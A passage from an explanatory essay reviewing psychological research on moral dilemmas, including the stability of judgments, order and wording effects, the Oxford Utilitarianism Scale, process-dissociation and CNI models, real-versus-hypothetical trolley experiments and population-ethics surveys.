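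The purpose of the measurement also matters. A psychologist may want to know which of two people leans more towards utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences for everyone's well-being. A correlation of 0.66 means that the higher scorer stays ahead in about 73% of pairs when both are asked again, by the same bell-curve calculation used for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. That is useful in a large sample, and more dilemmas would improve it. In two further studies, with 130 and 327 people, Helzer and colleagues collected 32 judgments from each person in eight contexts known to affect such answers, and again found robust differences between people.

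Other researchers have used a single dilemma to classify people as utilitarian or not. On the average dilemma in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, about one participant in seven would have switched categories after a week. They call that level of error unacceptable, which seems right for a test of an individual, but it matters much less when comparing group averages.

### Did people think again?

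It is reasonable for people to change a verdict if they have found a good reason to. To check whether this explained the changes, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited everyone back for a third session after another week and analysed the answers of 241 people. They expected that changes based on reasons would last, that reflective people would make them more often, and that people would be able to report them.

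Many changes did not last. People who had reversed a rating in the first week had about five times the odds of reversing it again in the second. That doesn't show how many went back to their original view, but an analysis in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren's thesis on the same data, gives a better idea. A rating that rose by one point in one week fell, on average, by about 0.39 points in the other. The figure would be zero if every change were permanent, and 0.5 if each person had a fixed opinion and every rating were that opinion plus random noise. On this simple model, nearly four fifths of the movement was temporary.

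Scores for open-minded thinking, enjoyment of thinking and resistance to trick maths questions did not predict who shifted. Enjoyment of thinking and resistance to trick questions did predict reversals, but only weakly and in opposite directions. Answers to the five questions about enjoyment of thinking also correlated poorly with one another.

Nearly half the participants said that they had thought about the stories or discussed them between sessions, and 16.2% said that they had changed their mind about at least one as a result. This group accounted for 16.7% of the shifts in the first week, so its members changed their ratings about as often as everyone else. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that such self-reports may be poor evidence of what participants actually thought.

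The study did nothing to make participants reflect, and few may have thought much about the shark and gas leak dilemmas during the week, so the results don't show that reasons can't change people's answers. Reflection evidently can change them. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 people, in which participants told to think about their reasons were consistently more sensitive to moral norms than those told to rely on intuition.

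If growing confidence had caused the shifts, ratings would have become more extreme. Only 45% of the shifts that stayed on one side of the scale were towards the extreme, about what chance would produce. The researchers did not test whether mood, tiredness or surroundings were responsible.

Answers became steadier with practice. Among the 241 people who completed all three sessions, the correlation between answers was 0.67 for the first and second sessions and 0.74 for the second and third. People may have remembered their earlier answers better, or answering twice may have helped them form an opinion, as the constructed view of preferences would predict.

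### Order, wording and context

Each participant saw the stories in the same order every time, so order cannot explain the changes from week to week, though it can still affect the answers. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order of hypothetical cases influenced professional philosophers about as much as it influenced two comparison groups. They then tried to eliminate the effect.

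That follow-up, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Everyone rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was Switch, in which the agent diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack where it kills one person. The other was either Push, in which the agent shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which a lever drops someone through a trapdoor.

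The average rating of Switch was 3.2 (somewhat good) when it came first and 4.2 (somewhat bad) when it came second. Relative to the typical spread between people (Cohen's d), the order effect was 0.62 for Switch, 0.31 for Drop and 0.18 for Push. People seem to have firmer views about pushing someone and, after condemning it, to carry some of that disapproval over to the switch. The share who gave Push and Switch the same rating was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first.

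The order effect was no smaller among philosophers who knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise in it or said they already had a stable opinion about it. It also did not shrink when the researchers imposed a 15-second delay and asked people to consider other versions of the case. People who received that instruction judged Push and Drop more harshly, but they remained just as sensitive to order.

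One could defend these people as trying to be consistent, since after condemning the push they notice that the switch also kills one to save five. Lombrozo (2009) found that when trolley cases that usually elicit different intuitions appeared side by side, only participants with consequentialist views, who judge acts by their results, moderated their judgments. The comparison seems to have led them, at least, to apply a general commitment. But a wish for consistency doesn't explain why the first case should set the standard for the second. People who start with the switch could just as well become more tolerant of the push, but this effect was much smaller.

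The order of cases might also change the principles that people endorse afterwards, which matters more for anyone interested in abstract ethical preferences. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this by asking about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed it after one order of cases and 46% after the other. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, so the effect did not replicate.

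The choice of cases still mattered. Among philosophers, 22% of those who had rated Push said that harming someone face to face was morally better than doing so less personally, compared with 32% of those who had rated Drop. Among non-philosophers, 60% endorsed double effect after Push and 50% after Drop, although a death is used as a means in both cases, so they do not differ on that doctrine. The non-philosophers may have endorsed the principle because it conveniently explained their dislike of pushing.

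Wording had an even larger effect than order. In another problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless officials adopt one of two programmes. One saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. In this problem and a similar one about a nuclear meltdown, 79% of philosophers and 83% of non-philosophers chose the gamble when the descriptions gave the number who would die, compared with 32% and 43% when they gave the number who would be saved. A person could reasonably prefer the safe option if they took "200 saved" to mean at least 200. That reading should be rarer among experts who know the problem, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no smaller effect among them.

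Some changes to a dilemma's description justify a different answer. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, compared language models with 132 people who chose between keeping and breaking a moral rule in 20 scenarios. Each person saw one version of each scenario. In the plain versions, 57% of choices favoured breaking the rule. Spelling out the good consequences raised this by 8.3 percentage points, describing suffering vividly by 10.5, and replacing a stranger with someone close, such as a family member, by 12.2. The margins of error overlap too much to tell which change had the largest effect.

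Those shifts are not inconsistencies in the way order effects are. Many people believe they owe more to their parents than to strangers, and breaking the law to get medicine for a parent follows from that belief. The added consequences and descriptions of suffering are harder to classify, since they mostly emphasise what the plain story already implied. The study compared different people's answers to each version, so it cannot show how many individuals would have changed their minds. The participants were mostly Europeans under 35. They were told to go with their gut feeling, which may have strengthened the effect of emotional details.

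### Can a moral theory rest on these verdicts?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong think that instability in moral judgments threatens reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls in which a philosopher revises general principles, considered judgments about cases, or both until they fit together. Two incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct. If nothing independent shows which one is mistaken, they argue, neither deserves trust, and a theory that must fit such judgments has a poor foundation.

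Rehren's thesis illustrates the point with a box of 100 thermometers, of which perhaps 20 are inaccurate. Nobody should trust the reading of a single thermometer picked at random. Some philosophers are less worried, and Demaree-Cotton has written that she might accept her moral judgments being off track 20% of the time. Rehren replies that scientists would not tolerate that error rate, although the stakes in science are often lower.

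The argument about the thermometers is weaker than it seems, because people can take several readings. Suppose everyone has a settled view and each answer has the same small chance of being a slip. A slip in just one of the two sessions produces a reversal, so a reversal rate of 14% requires slips in only about 8% of answers. If slips are independent, the majority verdict over three sessions would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Some people surely have no settled view of the gas leak, and a majority verdict means little for them. But reflective equilibrium does not require a verdict on every case. A philosopher can set Gas aside and keep Transplant, and can give more weight to a judgment that still seems right after some thought than to an answer in a one-dollar online survey.

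Order and wording effects are a more serious threat. They push many people in the same direction, so repeating the question under the same conditions reproduces the error. Even a perfectly stable answer may depend on which case came first. These effects also occur in people with the training and prior opinions that reflective equilibrium is supposed to rely on. The remedy is to vary the order and wording and see which verdicts stay the same. Condemnation of Push would change less than approval of Switch.

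### Are dilemmas less stable than other formats?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared their correlation of 0.66 with published correlations for other instruments and found little sign that people waver more about sacrificial dilemmas than about other moral questions. One might expect them to, because sacrificial dilemmas set two obligations against each other.

Some of those instruments come from the tradition of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who studied the level of people's moral reasoning. In his Moral Judgment Interview, according to Afifa and Zafar, the interviewer presents imaginary dilemmas and asks open, probing questions about the person's reasons. The interview has a reported test-retest correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.72 for the Sociomoral Reflection Measure, a short instrument from the same tradition. *The moral justification scale*, which uses six vignettes, reports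 correlations of 0.61 for reasoning based on care and 0.69 for reasoning based on justice after about two weeks. The correlations for the sacrificial dilemmas fall within this range, and also within the range for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

These numbers are a weak basis for a ranking. Kohlberg's interview scores the reasoning behind an answer, so a person could give the same verdict twice and get different scores. The low 0.44 therefore doesn't show that verdicts in his dilemmas are unstable.

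The comparison with questionnaire items is more direct, but the intervals are very different. Rehren's thesis reanalyses a survey in which 127 people rated the moral statements in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire three times. Depending on the foundation, 13–20% of ratings reversed over two and a half years, and 10–15% over the following year. The thesis concludes that the formats are about equally stable, partly on the basis of these figures, but 14% of the dilemma ratings reversed within only a week. The standard questionnaire scale also has no midpoint, so one step from mild disagreement to mild agreement counts as a reversal, whereas a dilemma rating has to move at least two points.

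On that evidence, responses to general statements look more stable than responses to sacrificial dilemmas, although people who stay in a survey for more than three years may be unusually consistent. However, the questionnaire's lower set of correlations came from a gap of only one month. Only a study that gives the same people both formats at the same intervals could settle this, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong call for one.

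Some moral opinions are steadier than others. Luttrell and Togans (2021) followed attitudes on 19 topics in five studies and found that the more people saw an attitude as a moral one, the more stable it was, even after accounting for how certain they were. The size of the effect varied by topic. Answers to dilemmas may therefore be unstable less because they concern morality than because people have never had to form a view about such unfamiliar cases. However, choices between kidney patients are less outlandish and are also unstable.

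## Measuring utilitarian views with dilemmas and with a questionnaire

Classical utilitarianism, the theory of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, departs from ordinary morality in two ways. It gives everyone's well-being equal weight, so people may not favour themselves, their families or their compatriots. It also recognises no rule against lying, breaking promises or killing when doing so would produce more well-being overall. A consistent utilitarian might have to give most of their income to strangers abroad, or kill one person to save five. Psychologists have tried to measure how far people lean towards utilitarianism with both sacrificial dilemmas and a questionnaire, so it is a good case for comparing how the two formats measure the same abstract view.

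### Why pushing a man off a bridge counted as utilitarian

A utilitarian should push the man off the footbridge, because five deaths are worse than one. A deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results, will usually refuse. The dilemma therefore looks like a simple test of which view a person holds, and psychologists routinely call approval of the push a "utilitarian judgment".

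Joshua Greene's brain-imaging work, first published in 2001, made this label popular. His team found more activity in areas then associated with emotion when people considered harming someone up close, as in Footbridge, than when they considered impersonal cases such as diverting a trolley with a switch. Greene later argued that refusals come from quick emotional reactions and approval of the sacrifice from effortful reasoning. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, point out a gap in this argument. The scans showed a difference between the two kinds of dilemma, but not between people who approved of acting and people who refused.

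The philosopher Guy Kahane objects to calling approval of the sacrifice "utilitarian". *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) starts from earlier research in which people with psychopathic traits were especially likely to approve of the sacrifice. This is puzzling because utilitarians are supposed to care about everybody, while psychopaths are notorious for caring only about themselves. Kahane argues that approving of the push shows only that a person will set aside one rule against killing. Egoists reject conventional moral rules too, as he argues in *Sidetracked by trolleys*. Approval also rises when the sacrifice benefits the person answering, or when the people saved belong to their own group, although neither should matter to a utilitarian.

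Kahane's group tested the objection in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* by comparing people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas with their willingness to donate to poor countries, their rejection of favouritism towards compatriots and their identification with humanity. People who approved of more sacrifices were no more impartial on these measures, and were less impartial on some. Another of his studies found that such people were no more willing to approve of lies that do more good than harm, so they had not given up moral rules in general.

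### Writing a questionnaire about utilitarianism

Kahane and colleagues developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale using statements meant to be specific enough to show what the theory demands, but short enough to cover more situations than a set of long dilemmas could. They think that simply describing utilitarianism and asking people whether they agree with it would mislead, because promoting everyone's happiness sounds attractive until people see what it would require of them. Earlier research also found that people who endorse utilitarian principles in the abstract do not tend to reject the opposing ones.

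They first gathered more than 200 items from earlier empirical studies. Most were variants of the push and switch dilemmas, so they also searched the philosophical literature for points on which utilitarianism conflicts with common sense. Removing duplicates and unclear items left 94. Eleven moral philosophers, including Peter Singer and several opponents of utilitarianism, rated how well each item would separate utilitarians from other people. The team revised many items in response and kept 77, which 960 people then rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

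Factor analysis identified four groups of correlated items. The team discarded the group on truth-telling and promises, since few people think lying is never allowed. They also discarded a group about rejecting traditional rules on matters such as sex and punishment, because many secular non-utilitarians also reject those rules. They then removed repetitive or poorly fitting items from the other two groups, which became the two subscales.

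- **Impartial beneficence** has five items. They concern giving up a leg to save a stranger's life, donating a kidney, caring equally about all human beings, giving away money one doesn't need, and whether failing to help is as wrong as doing harm.
- **Instrumental harm** has four items. They concern harming one innocent person to help several, torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb, temporary political oppression, and civilian deaths that save more lives overall.

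Some of these items are general principles, such as caring equally about everyone. Others, such as the ones about the leg and the bomb, are dilemmas compressed into a sentence. The scale is therefore less purely a questionnaire than its format suggests, though people still rate general claims about what is right rather than choosing what to do in a particular case.

### Two views that most people hold separately

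The two subscales were almost unrelated in ordinary people, with a correlation of 0.04 among the first 960 participants and 0.14 in a second sample of 282. Kahane and colleagues then gave the scale to 81 academics and graduate students in moral philosophy and found a correlation of 0.75. People who have studied utilitarianism tend to accept or reject it as a whole, while other people's views on helping strangers barely predict their views on harming innocents. The correlation for philosophers is probably somewhat inflated, because the team deliberately recruited from institutes known to lean towards utilitarianism and others known to oppose it, and such wide disagreement raises a correlation.

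The second sample also completed several other measures, and the table shows how each correlated with each subscale. For the sacrificial dilemmas, a positive number means that people with higher subscale scores found the killing less wrong.

| Measure | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with a full description of utilitarianism | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Approval of killing in three sacrificial dilemmas | 0.21 | 0.32 |
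| Condemning partiality in three "greater good" dilemmas | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Share of an imaginary $100 bonus given to charity | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Empathic concern | 0.33 | −0.16 |
| Identification with all humanity | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| Psychopathic traits | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Enjoyment of thinking | 0.06 | −0.03 |

The "greater good" dilemmas asked how wrong it would be to put oneself or one's own country first, for example when choosing a charity. Answers to them were not correlated with instrumental harm, and neither were donations, even though the money was imaginary. Empathic concern and identification with humanity went up with one subscale and down with the other, so a total score would hide most of what the scale shows. Psychopathic traits were linked only to instrumental harm (their correlation of 0.09 with the other subscale is too small to distinguish from zero), which supports Kahane's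 explanation of the earlier findings.

The results for the sacrificial dilemmas fit his argument less well, because people who scored high on impartial beneficence were also more willing to approve of the killing. The gap between 0.21 and 0.32 was small enough to be due to chance. Kahane and colleagues call this "somewhat puzzling" and suggest that the wording may have mattered, since these dilemmas asked what a third person should do and their earlier ones had asked "should you".

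Even the correlation of 0.32 is modest. Sacrificial dilemmas are supposed to capture the instrumental harm part of utilitarianism, yet differences in one measure account for only about a tenth of the differences in the other. Random error in two short measures explains some of the gap. The rest suggests that agreeing in general that it can be right to harm one innocent person to help several differs from approving of a particular killing.

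The scale also shows that utilitarians are rare. Only 5% of the first sample and 4% of the second averaged 5 or more out of 7 across all nine items. Sorting people into utilitarians and deontologists by their answers to Footbridge would count many more people as utilitarians.

### French and Turkish versions

Carron, Blanc and colleagues (2023), in *The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, adapted the questionnaire for France. Three translators produced separate French versions, a committee merged them, and a fourth translator translated the result back into English to check that the meaning had not changed. The 552 respondents were mostly young (average age 22), and 83% were women.

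The results again supported a two-part structure. A two-factor model had a fit index of 0.93, compared with 0.41 for a single factor, though 0.93 is below the 0.95 that Kahane's team required. The subscales were again unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. Impartial beneficence correlated at 0.29 with empathic concern and 0.01 with psychopathic traits. Instrumental harm correlated at −0.15 with empathic concern and 0.28 with psychopathic traits. These four correlations are close to the original ones.

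Internal consistency, or how closely people's answers to the items of one scale agree, was weaker. Researchers usually measure it with Cronbach's alpha and generally want at least 0.70. Instrumental harm scored 0.73 and impartial beneficence 0.67. Carron and colleagues asked everyone just once, so they have no evidence on whether people would give the same answers later.

Carron and colleagues also discuss a Turkish version, in which impartial beneficence was associated with more psychopathy and less empathy, and instrumental harm with less psychopathy and more empathy. They suggest that this surprising result may be due to cultural differences or to the fact that all the Turkish participants were students. It is hard to see why either would make callous people more willing to donate a kidney. A mistake in scoring or labelling the subscales would also produce a complete reversal, so it would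 be worth testing another Turkish sample before basing a theory on this result.

### The case for using many dilemmas

A dilemma makes a conflict between values more vivid than a one-sentence statement does. Some psychologists also defend the artificiality of these stories, arguing that removing everyday detail shows more clearly how moral thinking is structured. A researcher who uses a dozen dilemmas does not have to rely on anyone's peculiar reaction to a single one, such as the man on the bridge.

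In *Are Utilitarian/Deontological Preferences Unidimensional?*, Laakasuo and Sundvall (2016) tested whether a widely used set of 12 dilemmas measures a single dimension. In each dilemma, participants rated how acceptable it would be to kill or injure someone with their own hands, usually to save several others. Cronbach's alpha was 0.92 in a pilot with 57 people, and 0.88 to 0.89 in three larger studies with 156, 346 and 517 people. A one-factor model fitted the answers well once it allowed for some extra similarity between particular stories, such as three about sacrificing children and two set at sea. They concluded that the set measures a single dimension running from deontological to utilitarian, and that there might be one cognitive mechanism behind it. They recommended weighting the dilemmas, because some reflect the common factor better than others.

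The twelve dilemmas have an alpha of 0.89, compared with 0.73 for the questionnaire's four French instrumental harm items. The difference comes from the number of items, since alpha rises as items are added. The average correlation between any two items, calculated from these alphas, is about 0.40 in both cases.

The single dimension also doesn't contradict the two that Kahane found. All 12 dilemmas are about whether to harm somebody for a better outcome, and none is about how much a stranger abroad matters compared with a brother. A factor analysis can't detect a concern that no item measures. Laakasuo and Sundvall have shown that people's willingness to accept harm for a better outcome is fairly consistent from one story to another. Calling that willingness "utilitarian" requires a further argument, and Kahane's evidence counts against that label.

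### Separating concern for the five from tolerance of killing

Even within dilemmas, one rating can't show whether someone accepts the push because they may care a great deal about the five people or because they may not mind much about killing the one. Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski's process dissociation, introduced in 2013, addresses this by pairing each dilemma with a version in which the harm outweighs the benefit. For example, one version might ask about smothering a baby to stop soldiers from killing everyone in hiding, and the other about smothering the baby to stop them from taking some food. People who care only about outcomes should accept the harm in the first version and reject it in the second, while people who care only about not harming should reject it in both.

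The method assumes that concern for outcomes decides an answer with probability U. When it does not, refusal to do harm decides with probability D. If neither does, the person accepts the harm. This gives two equations:

P(reject the harm when it is not worth it) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(reject the harm when it is worth it) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second from the first gives U, and D follows:

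U = P(reject when not worth it) − P(reject when worth it)

D = P(reject when worth it) / (1 − U)

Suppose Anna and Ben both reject half of the worthwhile harms, so they would get the same score on an ordinary set of dilemmas. Anna rejects 90% of the pointless harms and Ben only 60%. Anna's U is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and her D is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. Ben's U is 0.1 and his D is about 0.56. Anna cares more than Ben about both outcomes and not doing harm, but these two differences cancel out in the ordinary score.

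In these dilemmas, refusing to harm still always means doing nothing, so someone who simply dislikes intervening will look principled. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* raises this problem among other criticisms of trolley-type cases, and offers dilemmas drawn from historical events as a more realistic alternative. Gawronski's later CNI model addresses the problem by adding cases in which a moral norm requires action, such as giving a patient a treatment they need. Its three parameters are sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). The table gives the chance that a person acts in each of the four kinds of case, with an example in which C is 0.3, N is 0.4 and I is 0.5.

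| Moral norm | Result of acting | Chance of acting | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forbids the act | Better overall | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 51% |
| Forbids the act | Worse overall | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 21% |
| Requires the act | Better overall | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 79% |
| Requires the act | Worse overall | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 49% |

Better consequences raise the chance of acting by 30 percentage points under either norm, so C is 0.3. If this increase differed greatly between the two norms in real data, the model would be wrong. Changing the norm from forbidding action to requiring it adds 28 points. This increase equals (1 − C) × N, so N is 0.4. An I of 0.5 means no leaning towards either action or inaction when neither consequences nor norms decide the response.

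Carron and colleagues report that Anita Körner's team found that people who scored high on the Oxford scale favoured sacrifices more, but mainly because they were less sensitive to norms, not because they paid more attention to consequences. This is evidence against treating approval of the sacrifice as a sign of concern for the greater good.

### Criticism of the models

Kahane and colleagues call process dissociation a significant advance but say it does not solve their problem. Someone who prefers saving five lives to saving one in an emergency sacrifices nothing of their own, and all the potential victims are equally close to them. Someone can therefore have a high U and still never give money to strangers abroad.

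Quinlan and Cohen make the more basic objection that both models assume what researchers use them to show. The models assume that only the listed concerns can decide an answer, that each concern always favours the response the researcher has assigned to it, and that people never misapply it. If someone means to choose the best outcome but misreads the question, the models treat outcomes as having had no influence on their answer.

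A perfect utilitarian who gives the wrong answer by accident 10% of the time would reject 90% of the pointless harms and 10% of the worthwhile ones. Her U would be 0.8, which is reasonable, but her D would be 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, even though she has no objection to harm as such. Errors on this scale are plausible, since about one in seven ratings of sacrificial dilemmas reversed within a week. The CNI model describes her more accurately. Her answers don't depend on the norm, so N is correctly 0, and the errors only lower C from 1 to 0.8. Quinlan and Cohen's point about errors is therefore a stronger objection to process dissociation than to the CNI model.

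Their other two points apply to both. However, a researcher can use U or C to describe how much people's answers change when the consequences change, without any theory of how people think. The researcher can't infer from either number that someone reasoned like a utilitarian.

### One mouse or five

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested whether people's answers to moral dilemmas are related to what they actually do. Students at Ghent University first rated the options in ten hypothetical dilemmas online. A week or two later, each came to a laboratory and saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. The experimenter explained that a very painful but non-lethal shock would hit the five in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the one. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned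 that only afterwards. Another group read a description of the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

Of the 83 students who imagined the choice, 34% left the five mice to be shocked, compared with 16% of the 192 who faced it. This conflicts with Greene's theory, which predicts more refusals in a real situation because the emotions are stronger.

Answers to the ten dilemmas predicted the imagined choice. Each extra point of approval for sacrifices, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14. For the real choice, the odds ratio was 1.35, which Bostyn and colleagues could not distinguish from no effect. Empathy, psychopathic traits, enjoyment of thinking and concern for animals did not predict the real choice either. But students who had approved of more sacrifices doubted their decision less in the real choice, felt less uncomfortable about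 it and, if they pressed the button, pressed it sooner.

Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour. Because they found no link with psychopathy, they also inferred that the students who pressed the button were moved by real concern for the greater good. That inference goes too far, since the absence of one bad motive doesn't show that the students had a particular good one.

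### What the mouse study can support

The conclusion about prediction is also less certain than it seems. Only about 31 students refused to press the button, and a choice that so few people make is hard to predict. The published statistics imply a plausible range of about 0.7 to 2.7 for the real choice, which includes the 2.14 found for the imagined one. The study therefore does not show that the dilemmas predict real choices any worse than imagined ones.

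Plunkett and Greene (2019) agree that studying hypothetical judgments can't replace studying real decisions, but they object to how Bostyn's team measured the judgments. Most researchers ask for a single verdict on the sacrifice, which forces people to weigh it against the alternative. The Ghent students rated the two options separately, and the main analysis used only their ratings of the sacrifice. A student who found both options fairly appropriate would count as more consequentialist than one who found both inappropriate, though neither had shown a preference. The two ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.12), which supports the objection.

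In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford note that they had made comparisons of this kind earlier. They point out that the relevant test is whether people's judgment of a case predicts what they do in that same case, whereas Bostyn's team used answers to quite different stories. They think hypothetical judgments probably have predictive power.

In their reply, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2019) stress that their conclusion rested on three findings, beginning with the higher rate of intervention in the real situation. Some of that difference, the gap between 34% and 16%, may be an order effect. The students who imagined the mice had just finished ten dilemmas, most of them about harming someone up close, while the others had finished them at least a week before. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that people judge the switch more harshly straight after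 condemning the push, and the mouse dilemma is a version of the switch.

The students could also have suspected a trick. On average, they put the chance of no shock at 55%. Most still felt very uncomfortable, and excluding the 12 who were certain there would be none did not change the results.

Białek and colleagues (2019) question whether behaviour is the right standard. Hardly anyone will ever face a real trolley problem, but everybody judges other people's decisions, and those judgments matter in their own right. This is especially relevant to abstract ethical preferences, because someone may sincerely believe that it is wrong to use one creature to save others and still press the button under time pressure. Their behaviour would then show weakness or haste, and would not be a better guide to their principles than their judgment.

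### Real shocks to people

Bostyn's group later repeated the experiment with human victims. In the two studies in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants decided whether two people should receive a painful but safe electric shock or a third person should receive it instead. This time the shocks were real. Answers to hypothetical dilemmas predicted the choices "moderately", according to the paper, though Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". The new studies did not replicate the earlier finding of no connection.

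Each participant then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share out the pain. Bostyn adds that the first decision did not help predict the second. The two statements are compatible, because if 80% of people chose to shock the one person each time, whatever they had chosen before, 32% would switch by chance.

The participants' reasons are a problem for any method that sorts people into utilitarians and deontologists, because a participant who spared the lone victim out of sympathy would count as a deontologist. Some participants talked about minimising harm or refusing to cause it. Others thought the pair should get the pain because it is easier to bear in company, or wanted to leave the matter to fate. These reasons support Quinlan and Cohen's claim that the standard models leave out much of what decides an answer.

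### A tool that assigns users a moral theory

Some computer scientists want to use such measurements to configure machines. Rautenbach and Keet's model, Genet, lets users choose which moral theory an automated agent should follow, but most users do not know the names of the theories. In a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users’ Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents*, Seakgwa (2024) tried to infer each user's theory from their answers.

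Seakgwa built three prototypes that each assigned a moral theory to the user. The first used psychological questionnaires, including the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale and a scale for egoism. The second presented scenarios about values, an approach from research on human-computer interaction, and the third used philosophical thought experiments. Twenty people tried the prototypes and rated how easy they were to use. To test accuracy, Seakgwa checked whether the assigned theory matched the user's agreement with explicit statements of moral theories and their verdicts on a separate set of scenarios.

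All three were acceptably easy to use and equally inaccurate. Seakgwa concludes that even validated questionnaires cannot predict moral judgments, at least for some users. But that result was likely with 20 participants. The correlation between instrumental harm and sacrificial dilemmas in Kahane's data was 0.32, and a study of this size would fail to detect a correlation that strong about 70% of the time.

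With a larger sample, researchers might find the relationship, but the assignments would still not be reliable for individuals. A larger sample also would not justify the assumption that each user has one preferred theory. In Kahane's second sample, about 40% of people scored high on one subscale and low on the other. An agent that followed all of utilitarianism on their behalf would probably do things they think are wrong.

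## Asking directly about happiness, suffering and population size

Utilitarians want the best outcome overall, but two people who agree with every item on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale can still disagree about which outcome is best. For example, suppose a world has 750 very happy people and 250 people who are as miserable as the others are happy. It is better for this world to exist than not if happiness and suffering count equally, but worse if suffering counts four times as much, because 250 × 4 is more than 750. Trolley dilemmas don't measure how much weight a person gives to suffering relative to happiness.

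Population size raises a further problem because average and total happiness can rank populations differently. On a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss), 1,000 people at +100 have a higher average than 100,000 people at +90, but the larger population has ninety times as much happiness in total. The smaller population is better according to averagism, and the larger is better according to totalism. Both views have implications that most people find hard to accept. Averagism implies that adding a person in agony to a world of ten people improves it if the other ten are suffering slightly more. Totalism implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one in which everyone is perfectly happy, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion.

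Philosophers also disagree about whether creating happy people is good. Many find it intuitive that an extra happy life is neither good nor bad, but that an extra miserable one is bad. They call this the asymmetry.

### A ratio of goods to bads

David Althaus, who later co-wrote the main experiments on these questions, proposed summarising part of a person's view in one number, the normative ratio. Someone with a ratio of 100 to 1 thinks reducing bad things is a hundred times as important as increasing good ones. A researcher could describe a world in which X people live in a utopia and 100 others suffer extremely, then ask respondents for the smallest X at which they would create it. Althaus wanted to put about thirty such questions to a few hundred effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The answers might help them choose between preventing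 human extinction and preventing futures full of suffering.

Althaus doubts that happiness and suffering have objective units, so a ratio means little unless the question specifies which kinds of happiness and suffering to compare. Two respondents with the same values may give very different ratios if one takes "extreme suffering" to mean depression and the other takes it to mean torture. One person may also have several ratios. In Althaus's example, someone demands many years of a flourishing life in exchange for a minute of torture, but would accept a week of depression for one hour of such a life. People may also answer differently when asked about "preserving" a world than about "creating" one.

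Althaus's solution was to rank the respondents on each question and check whether the same people ranked near the top each time. If they did, the survey would show who gives suffering more weight than others do, but not how much happiness is enough to outweigh it. Althaus conceded that people might make up their numbers and change them within weeks, but thought this was often still better than making up the whole decision.

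### How many happy people make up for the unhappy ones

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with Americans and analyses 4,191 sets of answers. In the first, 474 participants read about people who were either extremely happy, as if falling in love, or extremely unhappy, as if being tortured. Some participants imagined a world of 1,000 such people and said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed. They answered 76% on average, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. Others said what percentage of a life would have to be happy, and answered 75% on average.

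People could give this answer even if they weigh equal amounts of happiness and suffering equally, because torture may be more intense than falling in love. The team therefore told another 278 participants that the experiences were mild and exactly equal in intensity, so that an hour of each would leave a person neutral overall. The average fell to 62% for a world and 60% for a life, a happy-to-unhappy ratio of roughly 1.5 to 1. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, so a large group weighs happiness and suffering equally even though the average is higher.

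A third experiment, with 356 people, varied the intensity using the scale from −100 to +100. The last column of the table shows the answer someone would give if they took the scale literally and weighted both sides equally.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share of happy people required | Share required with equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme (+100) | Extreme (−100) | 72% | just over 50% |
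| Mild (+1) | Mild (−1) | 65% | just over 50% |
| Mild (+1) | Extreme (−100) | 82% | just over 99% |
| Extreme (+100) | Mild (−1) | 62% | about 1% |

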